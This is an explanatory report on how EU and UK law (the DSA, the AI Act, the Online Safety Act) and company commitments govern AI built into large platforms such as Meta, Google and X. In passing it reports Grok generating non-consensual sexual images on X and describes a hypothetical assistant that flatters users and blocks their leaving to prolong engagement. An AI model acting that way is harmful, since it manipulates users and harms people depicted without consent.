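# Institutional frameworks for keeping AI inside large online platforms under human values and control

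## What AI inside platforms does and what controlling it means

Large online platforms are services such as Facebook, YouTube, Google Search and X, where hundreds of millions or billions of people read, watch, search, talk and buy. Software has long determined what these services show each person. In the past few years, they have added AI that answers questions, makes pictures and carries out tasks. Platform-embedded AI means any AI system that runs as part of such a service. It differs from a standalone chatbot, which people reach through its own site or app, because the platform company also decides who gets the AI, which personal data it receives and where its output goes. Governments, companies, courts and researchers disagree about who should control such AI and how.

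### Four kinds of platform AI

The most widely used kind is the recommender system, which chooses and orders what each user sees. It predicts how a person will react to each available post or video and puts the highest-scoring items at the top. The score comes from a ranking objective, usually a weighted sum of predicted actions, typically including likes, replies and watch time. These are engagement signals, meaning behaviour that a company treats as evidence of what people want. The feeds of Facebook and Instagram work roughly like this. Meta, which owns both, averaged 3.64 billion daily users across its apps in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). That total includes WhatsApp and Messenger, which people use mainly for messages, so the feeds reach somewhat fewer people.

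A built-in assistant answers questions inside a service that people came to for something else. Meta (2025) reported that its assistant, Meta AI, had more than 1 billion monthly users in October 2025. Google has two versions in its search engine: AI Overviews, which are short AI-written answers on the results page, and AI Mode, which turns a search into a conversation. By May 2026, AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had more than 1 billion, according to Google's chief executive in his speech to developers, *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026).

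Image generators make pictures or video from a description. Google's users had produced more than 50 billion images with its Nano Banana models by May 2026, and that month the company added a new video generator to YouTube Shorts, so that people can make and publish a clip in the same place. On the social network X, one family of models, Grok from X's parent company xAI, does three of the four jobs. Users can make images with Grok, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported in January 2026 that Grok also answers questions about posts and that a system based on Grok ranks the feed.

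The newest kind is the AI agent, which takes actions through a user's accounts. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) explains that a chatbot helps to draft a reply to a colleague's email, while an agent can read the email, work out an answer and send it. Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States. People can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it can open a browser, fill in forms, book travel and negotiate. By 21 October more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, but fewer use it regularly. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* drew on internal figures from around the start of October, which showed about 3 million people giving Muse at least one instruction a week. Agents still have far fewer users than feeds, though they can do more to any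 one person.

### What changes when a model moves into a platform

The same model can be a fairly modest product on its own site and a mass medium inside a platform. Four things change.

Existing users receive AI built into a platform by default. In May 2026 Google's standalone Gemini app had 900 million monthly users, a little over a third of the number for AI Overviews. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced on 28 October that the app had passed 1 billion. But people choose to open the app, whereas AI Overviews appear on the results page whether or not anyone asked for them, so the AI Overviews figure measures exposure more than choice. Fortune (2026) pointed out the commercial advantage, which is that Google can use its existing audience to distribute new AI across the world. Users may also be getting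 less choice. Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, describes AI Overviews, AI Mode and ordinary Search as becoming one product.

Platforms can also spread AI output immediately. A false or abusive answer in a private chat reaches one reader at first, but on a social network the same output can appear as a public post, and the recommender may then show it to many more people because users react to it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) treats this as a distinct source of danger. It sorts risks by whether they arise in a single model that many services rely on, several models that fail together, a model joined to a platform, or a model joined to an institution such as a court or a bank. Its example of a model joined to a platform is Grok, which produced sexual images of people without their consent at scale on X. The damage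 depended on both the image model and the network, so inspecting either one alone could have missed it.

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see in most regions. In Meta's own example, someone who chats about hiking may start to see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots. Users can adjust their feed and advertising settings, but those who use Meta AI cannot opt out, according to Reuters' *Meta to use AI chats to personalize content and ads from December* (2025). Meta excludes conversations about religion, health, politics, sexual orientation and a few other subjects when it selects advertisements, but its announcement does not promise the same for posts. Instagram's revised privacy policy also lets Meta use information from across its products to personalise the AI, according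 to Naidu's *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (2025). A platform's assistant may therefore start with years of likes, follows and messages, while a standalone chatbot starts with what a person types into it.

The last change concerns how platforms earn money from AI. According to Rijo, Google plans to get AI in Search right first and earn money from it later, but earning money is becoming more urgent. Southern (2026), in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*, reported that growth in Search revenue slowed for a second consecutive quarter in autumn 2026, and that Google gave AI Mode's lower earnings as one reason. Muse carries no advertising. It has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, and Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when the agent helps them complete a sale, according to Osmonbekov (2026),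 in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse eventually to earn more per user than Facebook, Instagram and the company's other apps do now, according to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*.

Suppose someone asks an agent to find a winter coat. The best result for that person might be a second-hand coat from a seller who pays Meta nothing, or no coat at all. Meta would earn no sales fee in either case. It would take a study of Muse's recommendations to find out whether the fee affects them. But the incentive exists even if engineers make no mistakes, which is why so much of the debate about platform AI concerns business models as well as the AI itself.

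### Whose values, and whose control

Two questions run through the whole debate, and people often answer one of them as though it settled the other.

The first is whose values the system serves. The main candidates are the user, the public that the system affects, the company and the state. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people it serves or affects value. It usually fails because the system pursues a poor substitute for what they value. For instance, Pichai reports that people who use the AI features in Search "use Search more", but a higher count of searches could mean either that the answers are good or that they leave people needing to ask again. A company can learn people's stated preferences through a survey or a "not interested" button, but those preferences may conflict with what the same people click on an hour later.

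Satisfying the user is not enough either. If someone asks an image generator for a sexual picture of a classmate and the system complies, the user gets exactly what he wants, but the classmate may never have opened the app. This would count as a success if alignment were defined only in terms of users, so the definition has to include everyone the system affects.

The second question is who can see what the system does, correct it or stop it. This could be the user, the company's staff, a regulator or a court. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, correct, override or stop an AI system. Oversight comes in degrees, and different people can hold different parts of it. For example, a user might be able to cancel a purchase without being able to find out why the agent suggested it. A regulator might have the power to demand documents but no way to shut the system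 down.

An AI system can be under firm human control without serving human values, and the reverse is also possible. A company's engineers may have complete control of a feed and use it to maximise time spent on the app. A government might closely oversee every assistant in the country and make them all repeat its opinions. Conversely, an assistant may serve its users very well while nobody outside the company can check it, in which case its good behaviour lasts only as long as the company wants it to.

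Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, gives users some control by asking for their approval before consequential actions and keeping a record of what it has done. Meta also says that conversations with Muse stay out of its advertising systems. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that this promise is for now "a policy rather than a property of the system", so Meta could change it. The company plans a confidential version that its own staff cannot observe. This would make the promise much firmer, but it would also remove one of the groups that could notice an agent doing harm, so it is not obvious that users would gain on balance.

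### Where control can act

Suppose a social network with 200 million users decides to add an assistant. It will answer questions in private messages, and anyone can call it into a public thread by typing its name. People can influence what happens next at five points.

The first point of control is training, when the developer picks the data, decides which answers to reward and teaches the model what to refuse. Company staff hold nearly all the control at this stage, and the developer may be a different company from the social network. Regulators can influence training if a law covers the model itself. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and serve as the basis for many products. It places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm tied to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model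 has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Hacker and colleagues object to this test because a smaller model deep inside an important service can do more damage than a huge one that few people use. Our imaginary assistant could easily run on a model below that threshold.

Product design makes the model part of the network. Product managers, whose targets are often growth and revenue, decide whether the assistant is on by default, whether it can read private messages, whether its public replies go into the recommender, whether its chats feed the advertising system, and whether users can remove it. These choices produce most of the changes described above without altering the model, so an outside body that examines only the model will not see them.

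At launch, the company can still withhold the assistant or release it to a few people first, so that fewer are exposed while faults come to light. Google released its agent Gemini Spark this way in May 2026, first to trusted testers and then to American subscribers on its top plan. The law can also require checks before launch. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets its strictest duties for very large online platforms and search engines, which are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated. These services must carry out an ad hoc risk assessment before launching a function likely to have a critical impact on their risks. In January 2026 the Commission opened a case on whether X had done this for Grok. The DSA uses "systemic risk" to mean a broad social harm arising from a service's design or use, so these duties depend on the service's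 reach rather than the size of its AI model.

Once the assistant is in use, more people have some control over it. Users can correct it, report an answer or refuse an action. Staff can watch for patterns, block certain requests and switch a feature off. This is also when staff first see how the assistant behaves with real people, who will try things that no tester thought of. But they can read only a tiny fraction of its answers. If each of the 200 million users asks one question a week, the assistant gives more than 28 million answers a day.

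The last point of control is correction after harm. The company can delete posts and retrain the model, a regulator can fine it, and a court can order changes or compensation. The evidence is strongest at this stage because the harm has happened and somebody can describe it. Such action can also change a platform's design. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states over social media's effects on teenagers' mental health, which included new limits on young people's accounts. But some harms cannot be reversed. Other people will have copied a fake sexual image long before any court judgment, and for reasons like this Hacker and colleagues count irreversibility among the marks of a systemic risk.

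Controlling an AI system early can prevent harm to everyone, but the people doing it have to guess what harm the system might cause. If they wait, they can act on facts, but too late to protect the first victims. Most serious proposals therefore call for control at more than one point, and they differ in which points they emphasize and who would exercise the control.

### Six views and four questions

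One view is that the platform should answer for all the AI it carries, whoever developed it, under laws such as the DSA. Another is that duties should attach to the AI system and its underlying model, wherever they run, as they do under the AI Act. Many companies would rather govern their own AI under public commitments, including frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Other people would rely on consumer law, child-safety law and the courts to protect users from harmful products, including companion chatbots, which offer continuing personal or emotional conversation. Some governments hold that the state should set the values that platform AI promotes. A sixth view is that governments should agree on common principles, because a regulator with power in one country may be overseeing a platform that operates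 in a hundred.

Four questions divide them. Which rules apply when a company builds an assistant into a platform that already has rules of its own? Do risk assessments, audits and fines change what platforms do, or mostly what they write down? Whose values should a feed or an assistant serve, and can engineers build those values in? Can people stay in control of systems that answer questions, publish content and make purchases for hundreds of millions of users at a time?

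## The view that the platform should answer for the AI it carries

Regulators in the EU and the UK put most of the responsibility for platform AI on the company that runs the service, whatever technology the service uses and whoever built it. They reason that the harm an AI system does depends on how many people it reaches and on the product around it, and that the company controls both.

Suppose a model gives dangerous dieting advice once in every 100,000 answers. A small website that serves 50,000 answers a day would produce one such answer every two days, and its staff could probably look into each complaint. The same model on the imaginary social network from the previous section, which serves more than 28 million answers a day, would produce over 280. The European Commission uses this kind of reasoning in *The application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), a review of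 which services the DSA covers. It argues that very large services cause social risks that differ in scope and impact from those of smaller ones, so their owners should carry the heaviest duties.

British ministers have put more weight on design. When the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, published rules to protect children online, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that most children do not go looking for harmful material and that "it just lands in their feeds", according to the BBC's *Overhaul algorithms and age checks or face fines, tech firms told*. The company that runs a feed can change that, unlike the person who made the harmful video. Similarly, a regulator that wants an AI assistant kept out of children's accounts should talk to the company that decides who gets it, since the model's developer may have no say.

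There is also a good reason not to write the duty around one technology. The European Union adopted the *Digital Services Act* in October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A law written only about feeds would have been out of date almost immediately, but the Act's risk duties refer to a service's "functionalities" and "algorithmic systems", so they can apply to an assistant without amendment.

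Putting the duty on the platform also gives regulators one company to hold responsible. Someone who reads a harmful answer in a public thread can't tell whether the fault lay in the model, the platform's instructions to the model, or the recommender that promoted the answer. If the platform is responsible for all three, a regulator can act before anyone works out which one was at fault.

### Which services count as very large

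Under the DSA, every online platform and search engine must publish its average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months. When a service reaches the threshold of 45 million users, about a tenth of the EU's population, the Commission designates it for the strictest duties, which start four months after it notifies the company. If a company withholds its figures, the Commission may designate the service using other information. The designation ends if the service stays below the threshold for a full year.

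By November 2025 the European Commission had designated 23 platforms and two search engines and had withdrawn one of those designations. It presents the shopping site Shein as evidence that the process works quickly. Shein opened to outside sellers in the EU in June 2023, reported 108 million monthly users in February 2024 and was designated two months later. But it then had four more months before its first duties applied, so they began about half a year after it reported more than twice the threshold number of users, and an AI product can change a great deal in that time.

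No such wait applies to an assistant inside a service that the Commission has already designated. If 60 million of our network's 200 million users live in the EU, the network already has these duties when its managers first discuss adding an assistant.

### Assessing and reducing the risks

Article 34 of the DSA requires the company to identify and assess the systemic risks that come from its service's design, functioning or use. The article lists four groups:

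- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression, non-discrimination, children's rights and consumer protection
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being

The company has to consider how its recommenders, content moderation, terms of service, advertising and use of data affect each risk. It must also consider deliberate manipulation of the service and differences between regions and languages. For the assistant, this could mean testing whether it refuses the same requests in Estonian as in English, and whether people can get it to post abuse by calling it into a thread and wording their request carefully.

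The company must do this every year, in addition to the ad hoc assessments before critical new functions. Article 34 gives no test for "critical", so the company makes the first judgement. Our assistant would almost certainly count as critical, since it talks to teenagers and can add text to any public thread, while a new colour for its button would not. The judgement is harder when engineers replace the underlying model with a newer one six months later. Users see the same button, but the assistant may behave quite differently, and a company in a hurry could persuade itself that nothing critical has changed.

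Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks that the company has found. It lists many possible measures, including redesigning features, testing and adapting algorithms, changing how advertising works, checking ages, and prominently marking realistic generated images of real people or events. The company chooses which to use and must consider how each would affect fundamental rights. Our network might keep the assistant out of children's accounts and its public replies out of the recommender. Either measure would probably reduce use of the assistant, so the people who want it to grow have a reason to prefer something milder, such as a warning label.

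### What users and researchers can find out

Article 27 of the DSA requires every platform that uses a recommender to explain the recommender's main parameters in its terms and conditions, in plain language. The explanation must cover the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Under Article 38, a very large platform must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, such as a feed of the newest posts from accounts the user follows. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

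Suppose the network ranks posts partly by what people tell the assistant, as Meta does in most regions. If these conversations became one of the main parameters, the network would have to disclose this and leave them out of the version without profiling. But neither article gives users a right to remove the assistant, and neither lets them choose the ranking objective unless the company already offers a choice.

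Under Article 40, the Commission and the national regulator, called the Digital Services Coordinator, can demand data and have the company explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. The coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base can also approve researchers to study systemic risks using the company's internal data. These researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge.

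A political scientist could use this route to request a sample of the assistant's public replies about an election, sorted by language. The company would have 15 days to ask for changes if it did not have the data or if access would seriously threaten its security or trade secrets. The coordinator would then have 15 days to decide. Researchers at charities and other non-profits can also get data that is already public on the service, even if they do not belong to a research organisation. Private conversations with the assistant would be much harder to study because they contain some of the most personal data a platform holds.

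### Checks inside the company and by auditors

Article 41 of the DSA also requires the company to have a compliance department that is independent of the teams who run the product. Its head must be a senior manager who reports directly to the company's governing body, and the company cannot remove that person without the governing body's approval. The governing body must review the company's approach to systemic risks at least once a year. If the compliance head warns the directors that the assistant is unsafe for teenagers, they would find it hard to claim later that they did not know.

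An outside auditor then checks whether the company has met its duties. The company pays for the audit, but Article 37 has rules to keep the auditor independent. The auditor may not sell the company other services on the same matters in the year before or after the audit, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and any opinion other than "positive" comes with recommendations. The company can reject these recommendations if it explains why and describes what it has done instead to address the problem.

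For the network and its new assistant, the timetable looks like this:

| When | What the network must do | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Finish a risk assessment that covers the assistant | The Commission and the coordinator, without undue delay once it is complete |
| By launch, in practice | Put measures in place against the risks found, and update the terms if the feed's main parameters change | Users see the new terms |
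| For at least three years | Keep the documents behind the assessment | The Commission or the coordinator, on request |
| Every six months | Report on content moderation and user numbers | The public |
| Every year | Assess the whole service again and undergo an audit | The Commission and the coordinator |
| Within a month of an auditor's recommendations | Adopt a report on how it will respond | The Commission and the coordinator |
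| Within three months of receiving the audit report | Publish the assessment, the measures, the audit and the response, apart from confidential parts | The public |

The network does not need anyone's permission to launch the assistant. It can do so the same afternoon it submits a proper assessment. The public may wait a year or more to read that assessment, because the deadline for publishing it runs from the next audit report. By then the engineers may well have replaced the model it describes.

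### What the Commission can do about a breach

The Commission can demand information, interview people who consent and inspect a company's premises, where its officials can require explanations of algorithms and business practices. Under the DSA it can also seek information from other businesses likely to know about a suspected breach. If our network licenses its model, officials could therefore question the developer, even though the duty to reduce the risks stays with the network.

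If users face an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures once it finds an apparent breach. This may be its most useful power over AI, because a full investigation can take years, while an abusive image can spread in an hour. A company can also offer commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it makes them legally binding and closes the case, but it can reopen the case if the company breaks them or gave misleading information.

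Otherwise, the Commission can formally decide that the company has broken the law and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €6 billion for a company that turns over €100 billion a year. It can also fine a company up to 1% for giving misleading answers to its questions. To force a company to comply, it can add penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €13.7 million a day for the same company. If everything else fails and serious harm continues, it can ask the national coordinator to seek to restrict access to the service. The company has the right to see the case against it and at least 14 days to reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

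### TikTok Lite and the duty to assess first

An early test of the pre-launch duty came in April 2024, when TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app with a rewards scheme, in France and Spain. *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok* (Lacourt, 2024) reports that users earned points by watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange them for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or coins for tipping creators. TikTok said it limited the scheme to adults who had verified their age. They could earn rewards for up to an hour of viewing a day, and TikTok capped the rewards at the equivalent of one euro, according to ABC News' *TikTok agrees to withdraw rewards feature after EU raised concerns*.

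On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to produce its risk assessment. Lacourt reports that the company missed the deadline even after the Commission extended it. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the scheme. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later. In August the company promised to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently and never to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. The European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024) records that this was the first case the Commission closed under the DSA, 105 days after opening it. A TikTok spokesperson told Euronews (2024) that the company was "pleased to have reached an amicable resolution".

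The case is good evidence that the duty can cover a product's design. The Commission objected to paying people to keep watching, not to any individual video, because it thought the payments could encourage addictive behaviour, especially in children. It acted while the scheme was running in only two countries.

Still, this was an unusually easy case for a regulator. TikTok had produced no assessment, which is far easier to prove than that an assessment is poor. If it had submitted one concluding that the risk was low, the Commission would have had to show what was wrong with it, and might have needed data that only TikTok held. TikTok could also give up the scheme without changing its main app. Because the case ended with commitments, the Commission never had to prove that the scheme was addictive or that TikTok had broken the law. A company that regards an AI assistant as the future of its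 business would probably resist more.

### The UK's Online Safety Act

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* covers far more services than the strictest part of the DSA, but a narrower set of harms. It applies to any "user-to-user service", meaning one where a user can encounter content that another user has created, uploaded or shared. Its basic duties have no equivalent of the DSA's 45 million threshold. Search engines have a parallel duty under the section *Illegal content risk assessment duties*.

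Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a company has to assess how likely people are to meet illegal content on its service, how likely criminals are to use the service and how much harm could follow. The part of the Act titled *Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services* includes the service's algorithms, how fast content can spread and the business model in this assessment. Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026) sorts more than 130 offences into 18 kinds of illegal content, including terrorism, fraud and the sharing of intimate images without consent. The company must rate its risk of each kind as negligible, low, medium or high. It must then take proportionate measures, which under the Act cover "algorithms and other features" as well as the removal of posts.

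The company must carry out a further assessment before making any significant change to a service's design or operation. Ofcom is much more specific about significant changes than Article 34 is about "critical" functions. Its examples of changes likely to be significant include a new recommender, a new machine-learning model within an existing recommender, a new function, a new source of revenue and a change in staff numbers that affects the company's ability to deal with risks. Ofcom adds that a fairly minor change to a large service is likely to have a significant impact. Our network would have to assess its assistant before launching it in the UK, and probably again before connecting it to the feed.

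According to Ofcom's *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act*, a newly launched service has three months after launch to finish its first assessment. A start-up could therefore release a group-chat assistant in January and assess it in March, while an established network would have to assess the same assistant before releasing it. This difference is consistent with the idea that reach determines harm, as long as the start-up stays small during those three months.

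The network must keep a written record of its assessment. If Ofcom places the network in a category with extra duties, the network must also send Ofcom a copy and publish a summary. Ofcom can require providers to hand over their assessments before then. In early 2025 it sent formal information requests to the providers of several services and gave them until 31 March to submit theirs.

Ofcom writes codes of practice that turn the general duties into specific steps, and companies can meet their duties by taking those steps. Ofcom (2024) published the first codes that December, with more than 40 measures against illegal content. It later wrote codes for protecting children, which include adjusting algorithms to filter out harmful material. On 16 November 2026 the government laid amendments to four codes and one new code before Parliament. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety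 Codes of Practice*, explains that these changes recommend tools to find previously unidentified child sexual abuse images, bans for users who generate or share such material, and action to remove illegal content from children's recommender feeds.

These rules apply to AI much as they apply to people. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) explains that AI-made text or images that users share with one another count as user-generated content. An AI tool that searches more than one website can count as a search service. The Act would therefore cover what our assistant writes in a public thread when a user calls it in, but answers that only one person sees fit these definitions less easily.

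If a company fails to assess its risks properly, Ofcom can require it to correct the failure and fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The percentage sets the limit for the largest platforms, and the fixed sum allows a substantial fine even for a company with almost no revenue. Ofcom can also ask the courts to block access to a site, according to Computing's *Ofcom publishes first set of new online safety rules*.

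### Whether the duties reach a system's goals

Suppose a platform's engineers train its AI assistant to keep conversations going for as long as possible. The assistant flatters people and asks another question whenever they try to leave, but it never writes anything illegal. Critics of online-safety law can argue that the law was designed for harmful posts and will miss a system like this, where the problem is the goal the AI was trained to pursue.

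The DSA has a fairly good answer. The risks it lists include risks to mental well-being and consumer protection, and its duties cover the design of algorithms. The TikTok Lite case shows that the European Commission will apply those duties to a feature designed to hold people's attention. The Commission calls the DSA "content agnostic", meaning that it sets procedures and leaves other laws to define what is illegal.

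The objection is harder to answer in the UK. Ofcom treats a change in a recommender's "Goal Criteria", such as starting to maximise viewing time or the diversity of posts, as a likely significant change. This comes close to regulating the ranking objective. But the resulting assessment concerns illegal content, so an assistant that flatters adults and does no harm beyond wasting their time could pass it easily. Children have more protection. Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026) describes its demands that the platforms children use most make their feeds safer and test their products rigorously.

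Even under the DSA, a system's goal matters only as a possible cause of a listed harm. A company has no duty to find out what its users want from a feed or an assistant, or to build one that provides it. If alignment means serving what people value, these laws can rule out some of the worst failures and still leave a platform full of AI that nobody would have chosen. Regulators could reasonably reply that this limit is deliberate, because a government agency that decided what every feed should aim for would have great power over what people read.

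### Companies as their own assessors

The other main objection is that the company chooses the measures by which it is judged. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, points out that companies have discretion over which systemic risks to reduce and how, under the Commission's supervision. Palumbo also notes how hard it is to assess risks to values as vague as "civic discourse", or to say when such a risk becomes systemic. A company could measure the assistant's effect on an election by counting false statements about polling dates, find hardly any and declare the risk low. A critic might care much more about whether the assistant describes one party more warmly than another. Both measures capture something real, but the company makes the first choice of which to use.

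Regulators' main reply is that the company knows its own system best. Only its staff can test an unreleased assistant, see how millions of people use it and change it quickly. The law therefore makes the company assess the risks and lets others check its work through audits, inspections and researchers' access to data, with fines for misleading information. In the UK, companies also have less freedom to choose which risks they examine. Ofcom publishes profiles of the features that tend to increase each kind of risk, and companies have to take these into account. They may use their own assessment method but must justify a separate rating for each of the 18 kinds of illegal content.

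This reply is convincing only if the checks are good, and the published assessments and the enforcement record so far give some reason to doubt that they are. The company also pays the auditor, though the fee can't depend on the result.

The law could instead make companies wait for a regulator's approval, as drug makers must. The Commission would then need enough skilled staff to test every important function on 20 or more very large services, several of which change weekly. Useful features, including safety features, would arrive late. And if an approved assistant harmed people, the company could cite the approval in its defence.

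## The view that the AI system and its model should be regulated directly

The DSA's strictest duties cover an AI system only while it is part of a very large service. People also use AI in standalone chatbots, office software and thousands of small apps, often built on the same model. Some lawmakers therefore want duties that apply to the AI wherever it runs. The leading example is the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024.

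### Why rules might follow the AI

A developer might license one model to our network and to 300 smaller services, and that model might have learned in training to tell people with chest pain to wait until morning. The DSA would require the network to look for flaws like this, but it would not require this of the 300 smaller services, which fall below its user threshold. Those that noticed the flaw anyway could do little more than add instructions and filters, because only the developer can retrain the model. A rule for the developer could get the flaw fixed in all 301 products at once.

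Reach is also a poor measure of some dangers. A false answer about polling dates does more damage if more people read it, but someone who wants to make a biological weapon may need only one good answer, which could come from a chatbot with a few thousand users. For a risk like this, it makes sense to test the model before anyone builds a product on it.

The AI Act divides most of its duties between two roles. A provider develops an AI system or model and offers it under its own name, while a deployer uses an AI system in its work. If our network builds its assistant on a licensed model, the model's developer is its provider and the network is the provider of the assistant. A shop that uses the network's AI tool to write advertisements is a deployer. Providers that put AI on the EU market have these duties wherever they are based, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made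 to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

The Act, the EU's main AI law, sorts AI systems by how dangerous their use is. It bans some uses, sets detailed rules for "high-risk" ones, requires disclosure for others and places very few requirements on the rest. According to CMPF, a media research centre at the European University Institute, most social media recommenders are in the last group, although the European Parliament originally wanted to treat them as high-risk. The Act therefore sets few specific rules for the most widely used kind of platform AI.

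### Bans and labels

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably weakens someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article separately bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in harmful ways. The EU has since added a ban on certain systems that generate sexual deepfakes.

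The European Commission's *Recital 29* includes manipulative techniques that people notice but cannot resist, and the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu also mentions harms that build up over time. The ban almost certainly doesn't apply if the assistant from the previous section, which flatters people to keep them talking, wastes an adult's evening. A regulator has a much better case if the assistant gradually persuades a lonely teenager to give up sleep and friends, but would still have to show that its techniques caused this, rather than something else in the teenager's life. CMPF thinks the ban could also apply to recommenders, where it would be even harder to distinguish manipulation from showing people things they like.

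Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a machine-readable form. The marking duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Deployers must disclose deepfakes.

A machine-readable mark helps someone scrolling through a feed only if the platform detects it and shows a label. The DSA can help, because it lists prominent labels among the measures for very large platforms. But labels don't prevent every harm, since a fake sexual picture of a classmate can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake.

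### Duties on the most capable models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took at least 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations and it can generate content such as text or images, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a legal blog. A ranker that only gives each post a score would not qualify. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them and have a copyright policy.

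Much heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. The threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations described earlier comes from the European Commission's *Article 51*. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters and the same training data comes to 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, above it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold.

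Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission cannot enforce the rules against providers of older models until 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

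### The code of practice and manipulation

A voluntary code of practice turns the duties on general-purpose models into specific steps. Its safety chapter commits a company to decide in advance which risks it would accept, test the model against them and send the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model. Companies that refuse to sign have the same legal duties but must show in another way that they have met them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists who has signed, and the European Commission (2026) has a similar list, updated on 18 November, for a separate code on marking AI output:

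| Company | Code for general-purpose models | Code for marking AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Not listed |
| xAI, X's parent company | Signed the safety chapter only | Not listed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| TikTok and its owner, ByteDance | Not listed | Not listed |

Meta's refusal matters most for platforms because so many people use its feeds and assistant. Euronews reported that the company argued the code restricts innovation.

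The safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. According to a comment by the European Partnership for Democracy (2025), it defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling someone to strategically distort behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" with persuasion, deception or personalised messages. This clearly includes a campaigner who uses our network's assistant to write ten million personalised lies about a candidate. It fits the flattering assistant less well, because that manipulation comes from the product itself and its purpose is to keep users talking.

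The European Partnership for Democracy wanted the code to name concrete threats to elections, such as fake calls that discourage people from voting. Signatories have since begun working on details. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting about realistic test scenarios, including manipulation through chatbots, apps and widely distributed AI content. If companies adopt such tests, they could learn how a model might behave on a platform before it is deployed there.

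### What recital 118 presumes

When a company builds a model into a very large platform, the DSA and the AI Act could both require it to assess many of the same risks. The AI Act addresses this overlap in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its reasons. Under *Recital 118* (ai-act-law.eu), AI inside a designated platform falls under the DSA's risk management, so the AI Act's "corresponding obligations" "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified" in the model.

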